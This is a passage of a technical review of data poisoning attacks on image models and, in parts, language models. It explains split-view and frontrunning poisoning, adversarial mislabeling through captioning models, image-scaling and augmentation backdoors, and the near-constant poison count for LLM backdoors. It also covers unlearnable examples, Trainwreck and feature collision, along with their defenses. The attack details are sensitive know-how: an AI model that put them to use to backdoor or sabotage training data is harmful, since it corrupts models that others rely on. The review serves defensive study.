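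Two changes would make frontrunning harder. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't predict when a given page would be copied. With an average review time of 2.5 hours, Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect about 89.5% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would reduce surviving vandalism by a factor of five. The NSA recommends both measures but warns that they depend on someone noticing the edit. An image with an invisible perturbation would probably survive any delay.

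### Posting on other people's pages

Many sites let strangers add content that nobody removes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they replaced comments in stored copies with their own, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates suggests that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes possible.

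The same method ruled out online advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract. Both results are about text, and pictures posted by strangers would go through different filters, so their poison rate could be much higher or lower. The method still applies to pictures, since the poison rate can't be estimated well from an attacker's access to a web page without measuring how much of the material survives.

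For crawled data, which has no trusted original to compute hashes from, the NSA suggests accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who owns a few domains. It looks weaker against one who posts automatically on hundreds of thousands of pages, and it would discard legitimate images that appear only once.

### False labels from honest labelers

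A split-view attacker can't change the captions in the index, but someone who publishes a page before the crawler arrives can write the caption too. LAION took its captions from alt text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image. It then used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its picture and dropped poor matches, so this filter may remove a crude mismatch. Where a developer pays annotators, a dishonest annotator can give false labels but usually can't change the pictures.

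Many developers of image generators now replace the original captions with ones written by a vision-language model, which takes pictures and writes text. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 generators and found that every documented one since DALL-E 3 in 2023 was trained this way. Automatic captioning defeats the simplest dirty-label attack, because it overwrites a false caption with a correct one.

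Using a captioning model to label training images also gives the attacker a new target. Wu and colleagues added faint perturbations to pictures so that the captioning model described something else. This is an ordinary input perturbation for the captioning model, but the wrong caption becomes a false label in another model's training set. The attacker only has to publish pictures, so for the model trained on them this is strictly an attack on data.

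The perturbations produced the intended captions more than 70% of the time on three public captioning models, and the attack also worked on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Generators trained on the resulting data produced the attacker's content for 94% to 99% of the poisoned prompts. For example, they drew sunflowers when asked for a cow. Simple image transformations removed most of the perturbations until the researchers adapted the attack to withstand them. A stronger cleaning method worked better but led to poorer captions.

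*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes a single pattern that covers about 1.2% of a picture and made a captioning model produce the attacker's chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time, whatever the picture showed. Parekh didn't train anything on those captions, and Wu and colleagues tested generators, not classifiers. But a developer who uses a captioning model to label pictures for a classifier would face the same mislabeling.

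### Pictures that change when resized

Most image classifiers take pictures of one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the training code shrinks larger ones. The simplest way to shrink a 1,120 by 1,120 picture to that size is to keep one pixel from each 5 by 5 block. An attacker who knows the method and the final size can replace just the pixels that it keeps, 4% of the total, with the pixels of a second picture. A person looking at the full-size picture sees the original with some faint speckling, but the network receives only the second picture.

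Xiao and colleagues described this image-scaling attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), Quiring and Rieck used it to hide backdoor triggers and clean-label poison from anyone inspecting the full-size files, and found that hiding the poison did not make it less effective. An annotator can label such a picture honestly and still produce a false label, because the annotator sees the full-size image while the network receives the scaled-down version. Checking file hashes does not help, because the file never changes.

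An unusually simple remedy for this attack is to have the code average all 25 pixels in each block. A hidden pixel then supplies only a twenty-fifth of the result, so even changing it from black to white moves the average by about 10 steps out of 255. To have more effect, the attacker would have to alter more pixels, which would make the second picture visible at full size. Quiring, Klein and colleagues recommend scaling methods of this kind in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). Reviewers can also look at the pictures after shrinking.

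### Attacks through the training code

Training code usually makes random changes to each picture every time it loads, such as cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colors, so that the network doesn't just memorize the originals. Many developers take the code for this step, called augmentation, from public libraries. Rance and colleagues, in *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022), hid backdoors in such code. The network trains on poisoned pictures that exist only in memory, while the files on disk stay clean.

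An attacker needs access to code to tamper with augmentation in memory, so this isn't strictly an attack on data, and defenses that examine the stored dataset won't detect it. The NSA advises developers to save each lasting change to an image, such as a crop, as a new entry in a signed database, and to stop training if the database fails its certificate check. Augmentation in memory adds no entry to that database, so a defender would have to examine the batches as the network receives them or verify the code itself.

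An attacker with access to the code may not need to change any images. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes attacks that change only the order in which a model receives its training data. Developers normally shuffle the data so that the peculiarities of individual batches roughly cancel out. The attacker instead picks clean images whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. These attacks slowed training, undid earlier progress and planted backdoors.

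The two-level formula for data-centric attacks can't represent this attack, because the average loss over the training set doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The attack exploits the difference between the ideal minimum and the path that a real training run takes. It therefore falls outside the data-centric model, and a clean dataset doesn't protect against it.

### Generators and pre-trained models

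Some developers add computer-generated pictures to their training sets, so the generator's supplier can tamper with their data. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that steers an image generator with a guide such as an outline drawing. They trained it on 1,000 images. When they poisoned 1% of these, a small logo in the guide made the generator produce an indecent picture in 64% to 98% of tests, depending on the dataset and the generator. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet, and anyone can upload one.

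Lapid and Dubin haven't shown that their backdoor can poison a classifier, because they examined the generated pictures and didn't train a classifier on them. The backdoor also needs the logo in the guide, so a developer who supplies clean guides should get clean pictures. The generators that Wu and colleagues poisoned seem more dangerous as a source of training data, because an ordinary request for a cow is enough to get a wrong picture. A developer would quickly notice sunflowers in the "cow" class, but might miss a subtler fault. This would be an attack on the classifier's data, even though the attacker tampered with another model's weights or training set.

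Developers also often start from someone else's trained model, which may already contain a backdoor, and continue training it on their own pictures. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) studied this risk in language-model agents, which carry out tasks using websites and software tools. It compared backdoored base models with poisoned training data and with web pages designed to mislead the program that collects training examples. All three attacks worked, even though the victim's own data was clean in the base-model case.

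Vision developers who download base models take the same kind of risk, though these experiments don't measure it for them. This attack requires control of the weights and doesn't target the victim's data, even if the supplier created the backdoor by poisoning. A hash of the model file proves only that the download matches what the supplier published. The NSA advises developers to ask for assurances about the training data as well, and developers can inspect the model for backdoors.

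### Evidence of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues searched for split-view poisoning that had already happened. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC3M, they compared images by visual similarity and found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

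Their search would have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying it, or who published poisoned pictures before the index existed. It also ended before much of the recent trade in expired domains took place. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government program on backdoored models, still describes poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". The documented attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal did not involve vision systems.

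Harmful material has remained in image datasets for a long time. LAION-5B came out in 2022, and others later discovered that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, its publisher released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched records of known illegal content. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the revision. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the links to influence a model, but they show how little a publisher may know about its own index.

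The clearest case of deliberate image poisoning is a form of protest. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed altered images that corrupt text-to-image generators trained on them. Their group released the method in early 2024 as a free tool for artists who object to companies copying their work, so poisoned images are very likely on the web already. Outsiders can't easily determine whether these images have affected any released generator, partly because some developers disclose so little. Wu and colleagues found no concrete information about the training data or captions of three of the 13 generators they studied.

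## How much poisoned data an attack needs

An attacker's budget can be measured as a share of the training set, a number of examples, money or time. Most papers report a share, but a smaller share of a larger dataset can be many more examples. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, while 0.01% of a web collection of 400 million images is 40,000.

| Training set | Examples | 0.01% of it | 1% of it | 250 examples as a share |
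|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 3 million | 300 | 30,000 | 0.008% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 40,000 | 4 million | 0.00006% |

If an attack needs a fixed share p of n examples, the attacker has to poison pn of them, so a larger dataset is safer. Adding clean data doesn't help against an attack that needs a fixed number m, because the required share m/n shrinks as the dataset grows. The price of an attack depends more on the number of poisoned images than on their share of the dataset. The roughly 40,000 LAION-400M images that an attacker could poison for $60 would have cost the same if the index had been twice as long.

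### Models trained on captioned images

The first good evidence in vision on whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned examples came from CLIP models. These have an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in the same space. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that, within each batch of captioned pictures, the vectors become more similar for true pairs and less similar for mismatched pairs. It needs no class labels. To use the model as a classifier, an engineer encodes phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the picture's.

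*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes attacks on contrastive image-text models that use very simple poison. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis paired one picture with captions about something else, such as basketball. Training can fit a false pair by moving either vector toward the other, but only moving the picture's vector helps the attacker. They varied the captions because moving one picture's vector is easier than moving the vectors of many captions. For a backdoor, they put a small checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave them all captions about the target label.

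On CC3M, poisoning three of the three million image-text pairs made the model choose the attacker's label from 1,000 options in 40% of trials. The backdoor needed more poisoned pairs, presumably because it has to work on any picture with the patch. It succeeded half the time with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset. Earlier clean-label attacks on other kinds of model had typically needed to poison about 1% of the data.

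Carlini and Terzis then held the number of backdoored pairs fixed and varied the amount of clean data. Measuring the attack's success directly at three poison rates had taken nearly 10,000 GPU hours, so they switched to a measure that needed less computation, which was how much more similar the vectors of two patched pictures are than those of two ordinary pictures. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or three million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, the backdoor stayed as strong up to a million examples but weakened at two and three million. Over most of this range, the number of poisoned pairs therefore mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

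Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks are harder to fit to either a constant count or a constant share of poisoned data. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs worked 20% of the time, half the success rate of three in three million, even though the share was the same and the count was five times as high. They trained 32 models per setting, so the gap amounts to about six models, and the two datasets differ in more than size. The difference is weak evidence, but it doesn't support a constant count.

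The split-view test on LAION-400M also doesn't establish the minimum number of poisoned images needed at that scale, because Carlini and colleagues trained only one model and didn't try fewer than 1,000 images per target.

The quality of the poisoned data can matter as much as the quantity. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked CLIP models trained on a million image-caption pairs by giving target pictures false captions. It selected captions whose background details suited the false label, then generated more in the same style. With 35 captions for each of 24 target pictures, 23 of the 24 attacks worked on CC3M, compared with 15 for an earlier method. Success leveled off at about 35 captions per picture, or 0.0035% of the training set for each picture. The training set stayed at a million pairs throughout, so this result can't show whether success depends on the number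 of poisoned pairs or their share of the training set.

### The near-constant count in language models

The strongest evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. As is usual, they trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

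The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models were also trained on more text in this comparison, so their greater ability to learn from few examples might have masked some of the effect of dilution. The researchers checked this by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and found similar results.

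They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they fitted this curve to the attack success rate (ASR), with β poisoned examples among n in total:

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as log(log n). Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises that number by only three or four. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas might fit about as well, so the curve only describes their experimental results.

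Other training choices changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more than clean data did. In fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. Clean examples mixed in with the poison barely weakened the backdoor, but when all the poison came first, enough clean training afterwards nearly erased it. Possibly the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, and clean steps in between do little to undo the backdoor because clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

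### Whether the count carries over to images

That explanation would apply equally to images, and the CLIP experiments with 300 poisoned pairs fit it. But those experiments stopped at three million examples, and no published vision experiment seems to have repeated the test at hundreds of millions. The number 250 isn't special for images. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes over the data, so their models processed each poisoned image 30 times, whereas the Llama fine-tuning runs used each example once. The same number of poisoned files can therefore mean different amounts of exposure in different training runs.

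Recent vision studies mostly vary the amount of poison and keep the amount of clean data fixed. *Phantasia* (2026) attacks vision-language models during fine-tuning, and on a question-answering task its success rate was 73.07% with 1,000 poisoned samples and 73.27% with 3,000. The attack had plateaued by 1,000 samples, but without results for fewer samples or different amounts of clean data, these figures give little indication of the minimum it needs.

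*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) finds a lower limit. Three kinds of backdoor, planted during fine-tuning of LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, succeeded 57% to 100% of the time at a poison rate of 1% and never at 0.1%. The rest of the training setup stayed the same, so the limit could be either a minimum share of poisoned data or a minimum number of poisoned examples. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports a higher threshold for some image triggers, which did poorly at 1% on a related model and became reliable at about 5%.

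The threshold also depends on the trigger. *TooBad* (2026) attacks diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Two earlier attacks failed completely at poison rates below 5%, while *TooBad* succeeded 93% of the time at 1% and began to work at 0.2%. A defender who relied on the 5% figure would have overestimated the poison needed for the same dataset by a factor of at least five.

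These results make it plausible that backdooring a vision model takes a fixed number of poisoned examples, at least over moderate ranges of dataset size. They don't establish what that number is, and a defender can't safely infer it from a percentage measured on a small dataset.

### The ceiling on clean-label attacks

In the usual clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so the poison can't exceed that class's share of the data. With K classes of equal size, the ceiling is 1/K: 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. A 5% clean-label poison rate reported for CIFAR-10 is therefore impossible on the other two datasets.

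The ceiling is a lower percentage on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, but it allows more poisoned images. On ImageNet-1K, 0.1% of the 1.28 million images is about 1,300, while 1% of CIFAR-100 is 500. If an attack's success depends on the count, the attacker has more room on ImageNet-1K. The ceiling also assumes that the attacker alters existing images. An attacker who can add new, correctly labeled images enlarges the class and raises the ceiling.

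Clean-label attacks need more poisoned images because each one tends to achieve less. *Narcissus* (2022) compares dirty-label and clean-label versions of two standard backdoors and finds that, at the same poison rate, the clean-label version's success rate was lower by more than 76%. When the label is correct, the model can learn it from the object in the picture and is less likely to rely on the trigger.

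Poisoning most of a class can lower the model's accuracy on that class, a sign of tampering that an attacker would prefer to avoid. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) describes tests on CIFAR-10 that poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 of the target class's 5,000 images. With faint random noise as the trigger, raising the number from 1,000 to 4,000 lowered accuracy on that class slightly, from 91% to 88%.

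Attackers can run short of suitable captions even in image-caption datasets, which have no fixed classes. Carlini and colleagues relied on existing captions, so they could use only labels that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. Yao and colleagues could write their own captions, which was useful because in a collection of a million pairs, more than half of ImageNet's classes had too few suitable captions for an attack that needed 30.

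### Budgets measured in time

Any limit on the number of poisoned images is hard to justify if the attacker can simply keep posting more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit when the attacker is active. Each example has a "birth date", the time at which it became available for collection. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples but can't directly set their dates. Two quantities then describe the attack:

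earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Here t_end is when data collection ends, and t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest birth dates among the examples the attacker added or removed. If collection ends in December and the attacker was active from March to May of that year, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three. Neither value depends on how many images the attacker poisoned in that time.

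A defender can use these limits by training a separate classifier on each month's data and letting the latest 24 vote. An attacker who started three months ago can corrupt at most three of the 24 votes. Wang and Feizi tested this on news headlines sorted into 41 categories. Attacks that began within the last 8 to 11 months, or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months, could not change the result for a sizable share of the headlines that an ordinary model classified correctly.

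The experiment didn't test images, and its task was easier because every monthly classifier used the same pre-trained language network and learned only a final layer from about 2,700 headlines. If an attacker had poisoned that shared network, all 24 votes could have been wrong. Without the network, a month of data might be too little to train a good classifier, particularly for images.

The birth dates also have to be right. Vandalizing a page just before a snapshot fits the model well, since the attack is brief and the snapshot has a known date. Split-view poisoning doesn't fit, because a poisoned picture can carry a date from before the attack began, as when the index dates a picture to 2021 and a new domain owner replaces it in 2023. Dating pictures by download time would correct this, but someone who downloads the whole dataset in one week would then have dates from only that week, with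 no earlier months to outvote the poisoned data.

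## Poisoning that needs no trigger

Poisoning can harm a model even if the attacker never alters a test image. An availability attack can make the model useless, and targeted poisoning can make it misclassify one chosen image. Availability attacks on modern networks usually alter nearly the whole training set, whereas some targeted attacks have worked by altering 0.05% of it.

### Label flipping

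In label flipping, the simplest availability attack, the attacker gives some images wrong labels without changing the images themselves. Deep networks tolerate a surprising amount of mislabeling. In *Trainwreck*, Zahálka (2023) swapped randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images between classes until about a quarter were in the wrong class, which has the same effect as flipping a quarter of the labels. Training on this data reduced an EfficientNetV2 network's accuracy on clean test images from 89.6% to 81.2%. A ResNeXt network's accuracy fell further, from 88.1% to 69.3%.

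Choosing carefully which labels to exchange helps the attacker in some cases. Zahálka also retrained the final layer of a large pre-trained vision transformer on the mislabeled data. Random exchanges lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 96.4%, but exchanges between the most similar classes lowered it to 89.7%. The choice made almost no difference on ResNeXt.

Most recent availability attacks on images perturb the pictures but keep the correct labels, because a reviewer who found trucks and ships in the "dog" folder would know something was wrong.

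### Error-maximizing perturbations

Solving the two-level problem for an availability attack would mean finding the perturbations that give the *trained* model the highest loss on clean images. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, replaced this with a much easier problem. They trained a network on clean images, froze its parameters θ*, and perturbed every training image to raise that network's loss:

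max Σ L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ 8/255 in the L-infinity norm

The attacker alters images to fool a trained model, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, but the altered images then go into someone else's training set with their correct labels. The victim trains a new network on them from scratch, and the attacker doesn't need to know that network's architecture.

When Fowl and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images, the trained network's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered it only to 90.52%. Random guessing would score 10%, so the poisoned network had learned something systematically wrong. Their explanation is that a perturbed picture of a dog contains faint patterns that networks associate with another class, such as cats, while its label is still "dog". A network trained on many such pictures learns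 to associate cat patterns with the label "dog", so it classifies real cats as dogs.

To test this, they relabeled each poisoned picture with the original network's prediction for it. Training on those "wrong" labels raised clean accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbed pictures contained useful information about the other classes. A victim can't use this relabeling as a defense, because it requires the original network and therefore the clean data.

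The problem does not show up during training. The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its perturbed training pictures correctly, but only about 6% of the unperturbed versions of the same pictures. A clean test set would reveal the problem immediately, but not its cause.

On ImageNet, the attack lowered accuracy only from 66.56% to 36.63% when its perturbations simply raised the loss, possibly because they pushed most images toward a few of the 1,000 classes. When Fowl and colleagues instead perturbed the images in each class toward one fixed wrong class, accuracy fell to 1.45%.

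### Unlearnable examples and the shortcut account

Lowering the training loss works nearly as well as raising it. The method, which dates from 2021, looks for perturbations that make the training pictures as easy as possible to fit:

min over δ, min over θ, of the average of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Both levels minimize the same loss, so researchers call this a min-min problem. To solve it approximately, the attacker trains a surrogate network on the perturbed pictures for a few steps, adjusts the perturbations to lower the network's loss further, and repeats until the loss falls below a set threshold. The reasoning is that a network learns from its errors on the training data. If the perturbation has already brought the loss close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero, and the network learns almost nothing about the object in the picture.

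Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples, and many now use the name for any training set perturbed to resist learning. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on the min-min version of CIFAR-10 scored 19.85% on clean images.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked why opposite objectives have such similar effects. They trained linear models on the perturbations alone, giving each perturbation the label of its image. The models fitted the error-minimizing perturbations with 100% accuracy and the error-maximizing ones with 91.5% to 100%. On the clean images, the same kind of model reached only 49.9%.

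On this account, the perturbation is a shortcut. If a network can tell dogs from cats by a simple pattern, training does little to make it learn what dogs look like, and it fails on clean test pictures because they don't contain the pattern. Yu and colleagues tested whether any simple pattern would work by generating random patterns that clustered by class, without optimizing them against a network. These worked as well as the earlier attacks, and generating them for ImageNet took seconds instead of dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds unlearnable data using only linear classifiers, which fits this explanation.

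The shortcut account is incomplete, though. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that networks trained on unlearnable data do learn useful features, and that reweighting those features gives high test accuracy. The shortcut apparently affects the network's final decision more than what its earlier layers can detect. They also found perturbations that work even though a linear model can't separate them by class, so a linear pattern, though enough to make data unlearnable, isn't necessary.

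A trainer can remove the pattern when it is linear. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' method fits a linear model to the poisoned pictures, finds the directions in pixel space that the model relies on, and removes their components from every picture. It recovers the data well when all pictures in a class share a simple pattern. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) notes that the method is less effective against nonlinear perturbations.

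### What a small clean share does

All of these accuracies come from training sets in which every picture was perturbed. Fowl and colleagues also left part of CIFAR-10 clean, and compared a network trained on the mixture with one trained on the clean part alone:

| Clean share of the training set | Accuracy with the clean part alone | Accuracy with clean and poisoned parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.25% |
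| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

When one training picture in ten is clean, accuracy rises from 6.25% to 85.34%, so the attack fails as sabotage. Presumably the network can't fit the clean pictures using the perturbations, so it has to learn what the objects look like.

The poisoning largely succeeds for someone who only wants to keep their pictures from being useful. The 45,000 poisoned pictures added about three percentage points to the accuracy achieved with the 5,000 clean ones, instead of the roughly twelve they would have added without the poison.

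In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider it a serious weakness that unlearnable examples lose their effect when mixed with clean data, because trainers usually have some. They prove that their method raises the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier on the perturbed data. They also report that the protection survives mixing with clean pictures. But the Bayes error may still be small, since the pictures look natural and a person can presumably still label them.

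The effect of poisoning may depend on the share of clean images within a class rather than in the whole dataset. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, even though it was trained on clean photographs of everyone else. Someone whose older, unprotected photographs are already online would probably get much less protection.

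### Trainwreck

Zahálka designed Trainwreck for an attacker who wants to cost a company money. The attacker breaks into the company's systems and replaces its training set with a poisoned copy. If c(s) is the cost to the company at time s, and the damage lasts until time t, the total cost is:

C = ∫₀ᵗ c(s) ds

Zahálka simplifies this to the loss of accuracy multiplied by its duration. The attacker can't hide that the model is bad, but hopes the company's engineers will blame the network design or training settings and spend weeks investigating those instead of the data.

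For each class, Trainwreck uses a pre-trained network's features to find the most similar other class. It then computes a single perturbation, bounded by 8/255, that pushes pictures of the first class toward the second, and adds it to those pictures. The number of pictures in each class stays the same, so a defender can't detect the attack by counting them.

With every picture poisoned, EfficientNetV2's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 11.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.8% to 1.6% on CIFAR-100. The vision transformer with a retrained final layer lost only two points on CIFAR-10, from 98.0% to 96.0%, and about eight points on CIFAR-100. Many companies start from pre-trained models, so the larger drops probably overstate the risk to them.

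The cost formula also suggests that the strongest version of the attack isn't the most expensive for the victim, because nobody would deploy a model with 11.5% accuracy and its makers would investigate at once. Poisoning 50% to 80% of the images causes a moderate drop in accuracy that people might tolerate for longer, while poisoning less than half has little effect.

A company that keeps a clean copy of its data elsewhere can detect the attack by comparing file hashes, since its stored files, unlike pictures on the web, shouldn't change.

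### Protecting pictures from unwanted training

Availability attacks on images also have a defensive use. Here the "attacker" is someone who owns pictures, and the "victim" is anyone who trains on them without permission. Once someone has copied a protected picture, the owner can't update that copy, so the protection has to withstand removal methods that don't exist yet.

Artists can already use public tools of this kind, including Nightshade, Glaze and Mist. Glaze and Mist are meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. They perturb a painting so that its latent representation resembles those of unrelated pictures, and a generator trained on it learns the wrong style.

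Public access to such a tool is a weakness. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) considers a trainer who has a few unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones, such as photographs that other people took at the same party. The trainer runs these through the tool to get pairs of unprotected and protected pictures, then trains a diffusion model on the pairs to reverse the protection. The model can then clean protected pictures that were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the cleaned pictures were almost as accurate as classifiers trained on the unprotected originals.

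Two more recent image cleaners, from *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), need even less. Both are trained entirely on public data, without access to the protected pictures or the protection tool. They let image generators edit protected pictures again and make unlearnable examples usable for training. *DP^2-VL* (2026) protects private photographs from vision-language models. In the paper's tests, part of this protection survived JPEG compression, but a diffusion-based cleaner weakened it noticeably more. Making that cleaner stronger added little, possibly because it also began to erase details of the photographs.

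A trainer may not have to remove the perturbations if the network is already trained on other pictures. Nearly all earlier tests used networks trained from scratch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, repeated them with networks already trained on ImageNet. A pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with error-minimizing perturbations, compared with 84.10% on clean ones. Another protection method lowered accuracy only to 82.72%. Error-minimizing perturbations were more effective on a dataset of house numbers, where they reduced accuracy from 90.96% to 37.55%.

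Li and colleagues attribute this to features the network already has. A network that can recognize a dog before it trains on protected pictures doesn't need the shortcut. As they replaced the pre-trained layers with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time, the protection steadily recovered.

Their own method, BAIT, is designed to make the perturbation stronger than those features. It adds the "cat" perturbation to pictures of other classes and adjusts it until a pre-trained network classifies them as "cat". For a network that then trains on the protected pictures, the perturbations predict the labels better than the objects do. On CIFAR-10, BAIT lowered the accuracy of four pre-trained networks to between 14% and 22%.

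Other methods alter the latent representations that image generators use instead of altering pixels directly. These changes may be harder for cleaning methods to separate from the picture's content. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that its protection resists diffusion-based cleaning, and *DiffUE* (2026) reports resistance to several ways of relearning protected data. Adversarial training defeated earlier error-minimizing perturbations, so *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) redesigned them to withstand it.

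These results show that a new protection can beat existing removal methods, but an artist who publishes a picture today needs it to beat the next method too, which the results can't show. For now, it seems safer to treat such protection as a way to make unwanted training harder for a while.

### Feature collision

A targeted poisoner who controls the labels can add mislabeled copies of the chosen picture. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) showed how to get the same result with correct labels, using a method called feature collision.

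Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a certain photograph of a fish as a dog.

1. The attacker takes the fish photograph, called the target t, and an ordinary photograph of a dog, called the base b.
2. Starting from b, the attacker changes the pixels slightly until the picture's latent representation is close to that of t.
3. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", and it enters the training set.
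4. In latent space, this picture lies among the fish. To classify it as a dog, the network's final layer has to move its decision boundary, and the target, which lies right beside it, ends up on the "dog" side too.

Let φ(x) be the latent representation of x. The attacker computes the poisoned picture by solving:

min over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the picture is close to the fish in latent space, and the second is small when its pixels are close to the dog's. The number β sets the balance between them.

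Shafahi and colleagues tested poisoning without a trigger on a network pre-trained on ImageNet, retraining only its final layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish. One poisoned picture was enough to make the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. This case was unusually easy for the attacker because the final layer had more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture perfectly, including the poisoned one.

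An attack with a single poisoned picture failed when every layer was trained. The early layers changed so that they no longer gave the poisoned dog the features of a fish. The poisoned dog moved back among the other dogs in latent space, the target stayed where it was, and the decision boundary hardly moved. Feature collision exploits a flaw in one particular set of layers, and training those layers on the poisoned picture tends to correct the flaw.

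To prevent this, the attack used 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, it worked about 60% of the time for one pair of classes. The network was small, with a clean accuracy of 74.5%, and had been trained on clean data before it received the poison.

Feature collision is therefore mainly a threat to fine-tuning, where the victim starts from a public network and changes its early layers little or not at all. The attacker can download the same network and compute φ exactly. If the attacker doesn't know which network the victim uses, the collision may not carry over to it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) designs the poison against several networks at once to make this transfer more likely.

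### Gradient matching

If a mislabeled copy of the target were in the training set, its gradient at each step would move the parameters toward the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't add that copy. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) instead perturbs correctly labeled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction.

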